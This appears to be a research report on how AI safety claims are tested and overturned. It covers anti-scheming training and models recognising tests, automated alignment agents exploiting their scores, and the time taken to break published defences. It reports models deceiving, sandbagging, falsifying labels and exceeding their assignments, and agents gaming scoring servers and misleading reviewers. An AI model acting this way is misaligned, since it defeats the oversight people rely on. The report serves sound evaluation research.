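OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned with the developers' intentions while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo did not think current models were capable of the most worrying kinds of scheming, so the researchers measured a simpler behaviour, covert action, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Examples include lying, sabotaging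 useful work and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers never told a model to act covertly, but they put it in situations where doing so would help it reach a goal.

The safety metric is the rate of covert actions across the tests. The safety property is that the model does not deceive the people it works for, even when it believes nobody is checking.

### What the training changed

The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to read a set of rules and reason about them before it acts. The rules in this study prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to treat doubtful cases as violations and to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. OpenAI hoped that a model reasoning from principles would apply them in new situations. Penalising deception alone might only teach a model to deceive more carefully.

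Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training that covered one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The 26 evaluations covered sabotage and deliberate underperformance as well as rule-breaking, in more than 180 simulated environments ranging from software engineering and office work to games. Different researchers had built the evaluations with different methods, so this was a demanding held-out test.

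| Percent of trials | o3, before | o3, after | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning mentions a test | 2.3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models, but some of the remaining failures were serious. In some trials the model never considered the rules, and in others it reasoned about them and acted covertly anyway. In a few, it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the ones it had.

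The improvement was much smaller on a set of conversations chosen to resemble real ChatGPT use, where the rate of deception, such as claiming to have fixed code that still did not work, fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautioned that the two reductions are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and said it did not fully understand why the second was smaller.

The researchers also tested the result in two other ways. First, they trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the goal, but adversarial testing still found cases where the model pursued it. The researchers did not make the model resist the anti-scheming training, which made the test more lenient. Second, they followed the anti-scheming training with ordinary training in skills such as coding. The rate of covert actions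 rose from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, still far below the original 8.7 percent.

### How much of the fall came from recognising tests

A model that stops misbehaving in tests may have stopped misbehaving altogether or learned to hide it better, and its behaviour in the tests looks the same either way. Apollo had reason to take the second possibility seriously, because in March 2025 it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation.

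Both OpenAI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers found that this reasoning explicitly mentioned a test more often after the anti-scheming training, as the table shows. They then edited o3's reasoning to test whether these remarks affected behaviour. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about evaluation and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. The summaries that OpenAI and Apollo published give the direction of these effects but not their size.

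The table gives a rough limit on how much of the improvement stated awareness of being tested can explain. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5 percent of trials, so stated awareness can account for at most 4.5 percentage points of the 12.6-point fall in its rate of covert actions. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 points of an 8.4-point fall. Stated awareness therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, provided that both rates cover the same trials. The count would miss cases where a model recognised a test without saying so in writing.

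The reasoning is also hard to read because it can run to many pages without reaching a clear conclusion and contains odd vocabulary. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* mentions "watchers", which often stood for human overseers, and other words whose meaning shifted between passages.

In a separate experiment, Apollo found a much larger increase in test awareness, from 2.0 to 20.6 percent of samples. It compared an early and a late version of a model from an OpenAI training run that aimed only at general capabilities and included no safety or anti-scheming training. The figure does not measure the effect of anti-scheming training on o3 or o4-mini. It suggests that a developer who never trained against scheming would face the same problem, and that the problem will probably get worse.

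OpenAI and Apollo disclosed this weakness when they published the claim, so the discovery delay is zero. It is still unknown how much of the 30-fold improvement would carry over to situations that do not look like tests.

### Apollo's access and independence

Outsiders could not have made the same discovery by testing the released models, because OpenAI keeps the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini hidden. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to that reasoning during the project. Without it, Apollo could have counted covert actions but could not have counted or edited the models' remarks about tests.

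OpenAI led most of the training and Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, but Apollo also built training environments, and both teams had access to the training and test data. Apollo therefore had a stake in the method's success. It also depends on developers for access, and OpenAI announced in the same post that it had renewed their partnership. On the other hand, an organisation that specialises in scheming gains attention if scheming proves hard to remove. The 30-fold reduction would be more convincing from a group that had taken no part in the training. The evidence about test awareness is easier to trust because it weakened a result that OpenAI had reason to present as a success.

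In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. As competitors, they had no reason to flatter each other, but the models were already public, so the tests could not catch a problem before release.

In November 2026, OpenAI extended the arrangement with Apollo as part of agreements with four outside groups to work inside the company. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training has rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its reports because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI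 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo wants third-party evaluation of training runs to become standard.

### Looking for awareness inside the model

Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released soon after the anti-scheming study. The model showed that it recognised a test about 13 percent of the time, for example by telling the tester so, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" that had grown stronger during training. When they weakened these representations while the model ran, it mentioned tests much less often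 and in some cases misbehaved more.

Even then the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some of the improvement but not all. The company still could not rule out that this awareness had lowered the rate of deception in its tests. The method has the advantage of not depending on what the model writes, but it may change more than awareness. A model with a weaker sense of what is suspicious might behave worse for other reasons.

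Research on open models has confirmed that models' written remarks are a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could tell from every model's activations whether it was in a test, with a best AUC above 0.7, but these signals matched the models' remarks only in part. Apparent awareness also calls for caution, because in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) much of the models' success at telling tests from real use came from the format of the text. When the researchers swapped formats, the best AUC fell to 0.622.

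The same paper reports an effect opposite to the one in Sonnet 4.5. Pushing a small model's internal state towards "evaluation" made it more likely to comply with harmful HarmBench requests, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it less likely. The shift was 7.5 percentage points on 200 requests. So an internal state closer to "evaluation" does not always make a model behave better.

### When outside evaluators could not interpret their results

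By 2026, models' awareness of being tested was limiting what Apollo could conclude. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) stated in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo and OpenAI, that test awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to the commentary *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Apollo could not produce meaningful results on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised the tests too often.

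Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI printed that conclusion in the model's system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 trials, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo had three days for the tests and could read the reasoning on only two of those days.

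Apollo had to use GPT-5.5 for the comparison because OpenAI had not given it access to Sol's reasoning. The count for Astra may also be too low because, as Transformer points out, Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra before release. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in real use. The institute was not reassured by this possibility, because other developers' models had wrongly described parts of an environment as simulated before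 doing real harm.

### Comparing tests with real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. In a deployment simulation, a new model continues an old conversation from the point where a previous model replied. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that when the rate of a misbehaviour changed significantly between model versions, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for standard tests. When researchers asked a model directly whether it was being tested, it recognised standard tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the time.

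OpenAI tested Astra by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned evaluation in 9.6 percent of the tasks and Sol in 2.8 percent, so OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model mentioned it. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is a useful check, but the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the reduction could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

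On 3 November 2026 the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a more direct comparison of how six models respond to warnings and access restrictions in a test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. Surprisingly, all six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

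The likely explanation is how the models interpreted the test. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they misidentified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, they succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because a model that treats an instruction as planted will ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

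OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published a month later, acknowledges that evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. Models that scored higher on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them, but it could not measure how often any of them would misbehave.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the missing effect size

Anthropic's November 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. Their outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Three outside groups, including the UK institute, had tested the model before release.

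Anthropic also had an automated investigator examine the model's internal state during simulated conversations. In 43 percent of them, the investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot correct the other safety scores for the effect of test awareness.

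An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows what such a measurement might look like. peralice gave models a task on which they tend to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using a single environment, and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measures only how models behave when told they are in a test, not how often they would recognise one without being told. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its ways of measuring such recognition are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers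 believe.

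## Automated alignment researchers and their scores, 2026

In the earlier cases, people designed the safety method and chose the score that supported it, but by 2026 AI agents had begun to design the methods. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. It needs a score to judge which ideas work, and it can test hundreds of ideas within days. It is therefore much more likely than a human team to hit on a weakness in the score, and it may treat the resulting higher score as progress.

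### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers use a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the capable AI. The weak teacher labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong student is trained on those labels. Ideally, the student performs as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

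In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a score for this, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the accuracy of the weak teacher, S is the accuracy of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy the same student reaches with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student reaches 70 percent with the teacher's labels and 80 percent with correct ones, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as it would be with correct labels.

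*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise this number. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and stored code. The correct labels stayed on a remote server, which received an agent's predictions and returned a PGR.

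Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 percent of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means it is right 79.4 percent of the time.

The comparison favors the agents somewhat. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, and 800 hours is several times what two people work in a week. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

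### Four shortcuts

Wen and colleagues also built a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the student judges whether a solution is correct. They tried to remove patterns that an agent could exploit, but the agents found four kinds of shortcut that none of the researchers had predicted.

- Dataset patterns. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick the majority. In coding, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups were usually right.
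- Lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.
- Labels recovered through the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for one test example, left the rest alone and checked whether the PGR rose or fell, which revealed the correct label. It did this for the five examples it was least sure of.
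- Running the code. Agents wrote tests for the programs they were supposed to judge and ran them, which needs neither the teacher nor the student.

All four raise the PGR without improving supervision. A person overseeing an AI smarter than they are will not have a server that confirms their guesses, and will often have no test to run.

The researchers allowed unlimited submissions and admit that this turned their test set into a validation set, data that guides the choice of method. This can inflate scores substantially. If a method's true PGR is 0.50 and chance typically moves a run by 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.63. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same shortcuts.

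Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks. The researchers also ran the main experiment on the chat task because it had been harder to exploit. But agents can use lucky seeds and label recovery on any task scored through the server, including that one. The 0.97 is the best of many results on a test set that the agents could query freely, so an idea's success on other data is better evidence than that score.

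Wen and colleagues published the shortcuts together with the score, so the delay for these gaps is zero. They could find the shortcuts because they had the agents' code and logs. Someone who saw only the rising PGR would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Why the out-of-distribution test missed the patterns

Part of the test set was out-of-distribution, meaning its examples differed from the training data. For mathematics, the training problems came from a large general collection and the out-of-distribution problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition. For coding, the training problems were easy to medium and the out-of-distribution problems were medium-hard to very hard.

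These changes affected the questions, but the shortcuts relied on the candidate answers. Picking the most common answer works whenever the models that wrote the solutions agree on the right answer more often than on any one wrong answer, and that can hold for competition problems too. Grouping programs by the model that wrote them works if the same models wrote solutions to the hard problems. Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring ideas based on dataset patterns carried over to the out-of-distribution data. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets instead, and letting agents work on several datasets from the start.

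They ran a version of this test on two ideas from the chat task, applying each to mathematics and coding. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the method itself.

| Idea from the chat task | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best | 0.75 | worse than no improvement |

The best idea still did about twice as well on coding as the best method humans had tuned. The second-best idea relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

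A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method it tested as the agents' most effective, but the full write-up identifies it as one that estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right and had a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems untested at scale. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the weak signal they got from Sonnet 4 when they asked it to choose between two answers with a single letter, and suspect that a better way of asking would help. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents worked with.

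### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), guarded against several of these problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, training a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes per attempt.

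Their score resembled the PGR. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed:

closed = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the distance to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares, a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

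The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from stronger models. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the operating system blocked the agents from accessing.

The best methods closed between 26 percent of the distance, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking, which here means exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods were also audited with Petri, a tool in which an AI model talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. In these audits, the agents' methods did better than the untrained model in almost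 every case. They also worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train larger models. The larger model was 4.5 times the size of the original for deception and 4.7 times for power seeking, the biggest increase tested.

For the human comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to write down a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed 85 percent of the distance and six people's proposals closed 20 percent on average. Anthropic describes Claude's method as "20% better" than the best of those proposals.

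### What the August checks could miss

Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models, so it was not fully held out. They acknowledge this and treat Petri as the real test because they did not use its results to select anything. The held-out benchmarks also varied in how new they were. The prompt injection test moved to agents with tools, while the power-seeking test used different games from the same benchmark.

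The researchers ranked all valid methods for deception and prompt injection by the agents' score, then audited four methods from different points in each ranking. The score and the audit agreed for only one of the two failures. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Failure | Untrained | Lowest-ranked | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
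| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the top method covered about 86 percent of the distance to a perfect audit score of 1, close to the 79 percent that the agents' best method achieved on the benchmarks. For deception, the figure was 82 percent on the benchmarks but only about 28 percent in the audit. These figures need not match, because Petri's judge rates the worst behaviour in a conversation. But a reader who saw only the 82 percent would expect a far more honest model than the audit found. Moving from the middle of the deception ranking to the top brought no measurable gain in the audit. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish a pattern.

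The check that the methods preserved general ability was weak. It rejected a method only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's on at least one of three tests, which covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be noise on its own, but the chance of all ten scores falling would be 1 in 1,024 if rises and falls were equally likely and independent. They were not fully independent, since every run used the same 200 prompts. Passing shows only that the test was too small to detect the harm, as with the unlearning test that counted two models as the same when it found no significant difference.

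The result also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When a team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the distance on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 percent on two others. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark also had average changes close to zero on the unseen tests. In those runs, methods that also refused harmless requests scored much higher, and only a separate check for excessive refusal excluded them. Using several benchmarks reduces the risk that gains won't carry over to other tests, but people still have to choose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues admit that it is hard to foresee which ones will lead to general improvements.

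The tests did not cover attacks optimised against the finished model, because the jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks use static attacks and Petri invents new ones without optimising them. The researchers also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is known to weaken many safeguards. They note that some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them.

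An Opus 4.8 monitor checked the agents' records, including their reasoning, for cheating, and the researchers confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4 percent. In two-thirds of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. None of the attempts became a reported method. The 2.4 percent includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and its miss rate is unknown. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on reward hacking by research agents, cites a finding that benchmarks for such monitors may overstate how well the monitors work, because they use fairly short records and few kinds of cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its cheating in its reasoning, but expects that later models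 might not.

### When the audit became the target

Petri was a reasonable test of the ten main results because the agents had not optimised for it. In other experiments in the same report, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and used Petri scores to decide what to keep. This early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting version had closed 65 percent of the distance to a perfect audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

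Anthropic describes the new method as about 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, because it used only about 2,400 examples. But the production procedure has to make the model behave well in everything it does, while Sonnet 5 was working towards one audit of ten failures. The 65 percent is also the best of more than 50 results on that audit. Chen and colleagues say the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. A fair comparison would use an audit that neither procedure had been tuned on.

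Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, saw the same thing in its own runs. Its post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes teams of four to six Claude agents that submitted a couple of hundred results over about 16 hours. The organisers scored each submission on held-out data and posted the score on a leaderboard that all the agents could see.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The held-out score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought the run had gone well. The team then paused copies of the agents partway through and asked each copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without the competition. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public score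 as uninformative and was optimising the held-out one directly. A third had decided the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, because the leaderboard kept each agent's best result.

The team did not think this had spoiled the whole run. The team's detection method is also imperfect, because an agent can lie about its goal and a question about the competition hints at the answer. But the submissions were on record, and the researcher had still missed the problem.

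A more open-ended task went much worse. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and language models scored the drafts. The agents soon found that identical text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting the same draft. After about 150 submissions, the draft had hardly changed. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The researchers suspect that assigning the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this.

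In its most successful run, the score accidentally stopped being useful. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that survives fine-tuning, and their first attempts already achieved the maximum score. Since they could not raise it further, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The agents in a repeat run did the same. The team concludes that its best runs are those in which agents do not focus on raising a score, but two runs of one task cannot show whether the success came from the score's failure or from the task.

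### The argument that automated alignment is harder than it looks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI they believe is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a developer needs a well-founded estimate of the probability that its next model is not secretly working against it. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers measure proxies, judge how informative each one is, and combine the results into one estimate. Judging the proxies and combining the results are both what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that people tend to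 miss. In most sciences later experiments correct such errors, but here the correction might come only after a dangerous model is in use.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's for several reasons. Optimising for approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for, produce more work than people can read, and may eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. Agents' results are also more alike than people's, because the agents share weights and training.

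The 2026 experiments support parts of this. None of the April researchers predicted the shortcuts, and the shortcuts based on dataset patterns passed the check meant to catch them. Arcadia's researcher misjudged a run that had too many submissions to read closely. The evidence for similarity is stronger. Ninety-eight percent of the sycophancy methods in the August study used the same basic technique, and when Arcadia repeated its blog-post task with a different Claude model, the agents used the same resubmission trick.

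Similarity matters for the August safeguards because Claude models did much of the checking as well as the research. One Claude model wrote the methods, a copy of it approved the code, and another conducted and judged the Petri audits. Suppose each of three checks misses 10 percent of bad methods. One bad method in 1,000 gets past all three if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same methods. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the checks' mistakes overlap.

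Other parts of the argument have less support so far. The April shortcuts were easy to understand once someone looked at the code. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' ideas and spent far less time checking them than they would have spent coming up with them. Arcadia's agents described their work in increasingly obscure language as a run went on, which made checking harder but still possible.

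In reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Chen and colleagues say they consider their own task comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This is a fair reply about the scoring, since Bowkis and colleagues warn about tasks without such a measure. But people chose the benchmarks, and the runs with a single benchmark show how much that choice matters. Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead of an objective one.

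The central claim of Bowkis and colleagues is about errors that nobody detects, but published accounts can include only detected errors. To estimate how many go undetected, they propose telling an agent to hide mistakes in a body of research and counting how many a second team finds with the help of other agents. Arcadia plans a similar test, giving agents a hidden research objective and checking whether its oversight detects it.

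## How the routes compare and how long each took

The table lists one main claim from each of the eight cases and the time from the claim's first public version to the test that contradicted it. The last two delays are zero because the researchers reported the gap together with the claim.

| Claim | Metric | Claim date | Route | Who found the gap | Refutation date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
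| Defensive distillation stops adversarial examples | attack success rate | November 2015 | adaptive attack | outside researchers | 14 July 2016 | 8 months |
| Circuit breakers withstand powerful unseen attacks | attack success rate | 6 June 2024 | adaptive attack with the weights | outside researchers | 22 July 2024 | 46 days |
| RMU does not merely hide hazardous knowledge | accuracy on WMDP | March 2024 | fine-tuning recovery and edits to activations | outside researchers | September 2024 | 6 months |
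| TAR withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps | accuracy on WMDP after an attack | August 2024 | fine-tuning recovery | outside researchers | 10 December 2024 | 4 months |
| Sparse autoencoders find a model's concepts | reconstruction and interpretability scores | 4 October 2023 | downstream task | outside researchers, then proponents | January 2025 | nearly 16 months |
| The GPT-4o update improved its personality | user ratings and A/B tests | 25 April 2025 | ordinary use | users | 27 April 2025 | 2 days |
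| Anti-scheming training makes covert action 30 times rarer | rate of covert actions | September 2025 | outside audit | Apollo, working with OpenAI | same day | 0 |
| AI agents closed 97 percent of the weak-to-strong gap | performance gap recovered | April 2026 | reading the agents' code and logs | the method's own team | same day | 0 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. RMU's designers claimed that it did not merely hide the knowledge, and the partial recoveries of June and July 2024 were compatible with this claim, so the table uses the September test that recovered the full biology score. Sparse autoencoders had already lost to plain neurons in September 2024, but only on geographic facts, so their row uses *AxBench*, which covers 500 concepts, though neither sparse autoencoder test strictly refutes the 2023 paper.

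The delays range from zero to nearly 16 months. The median is just under three months, halfway between 46 days and four months. These figures cover only eight claims, most of them well known and all chosen because somebody found a gap, so they are not an estimate for safety claims in general.

### How far the median moves

| Change to the dating or the sample | Median delay |
|---|---|
| None | just under 3 months |
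| Leave out the two gaps reported with the claim | 5 months |
| Leave out sparse autoencoders | 46 days |
| Date circuit breakers by the people who jailbroke them in conversation (2 months) | 3 months |
| Date circuit breakers by the automated text attack (16 months) | 5 months |
| Date RMU by the first partial recovery (3 months) | just over 2 months |
| Use the ICLR 2018 defences in place of distillation (3 months or more) | 2 to 3 months |
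| Add ten more defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025 | at least 5 to 6 months |

A reader could therefore defend a median anywhere from six weeks to half a year. The last row adds ten defences, not twelve, because circuit breakers are already in the sample and nobody has established when Google first made claims for Model Armor. Several of the ten delays are minimums, so the true median could be higher. All ten also end on the same date, the day Nasr and colleagues published.

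Repairs complicate the count further. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes an image defence that he broke by changing one line of its designers' evaluation code. The designers added a component that their paper had not mentioned, and he broke that version with another one-line change. He then waited more than six weeks for a third version and broke it the day it arrived. Counting such repairs as new claims would make discovery look very fast.

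### Counts of broken defences

Nobody seems to have measured systematically how long published defences last. Researchers have only counted how many were broken, mostly defences for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten adversarial-example detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded, the seven ICLR 2018 defences and the thirteen from 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the total at over thirty peer-reviewed defences.

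To build a benchmark of whether AI agents can break defences on their own, they also searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. They kept the filter loose, so many of those papers probably do something else. Even so, refuters have tested only a small part of the field. The untested defences may not be sound, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they had selected in advance. There is no median delay yet for image defences as a whole, because most of the claims have no refutation date.

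Counts from neighbouring fields look similar. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) tested five defences meant to stop attackers from working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. All five leaked much more than their designers' tests had suggested. A well-tuned version of an older method that adds noise during training gave better privacy than any of them at similar accuracy.

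Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. Over 73 percent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When the reviewers tested a selection on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. The reviewers recorded the year of each claim but did not report how long refutation took.

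### Delay by route

The middle column uses only the eight cases. The right-hand column adds the other claims with usable dates about the same kinds of method. It counts the seven ICLR defences as one entry because they share a claim date and a refutation date.

| Route | The eight cases | With other dated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack | 46 days and 8 months; median about 5 months | 14 entries, 46 days to 20 months; median about 6 months |
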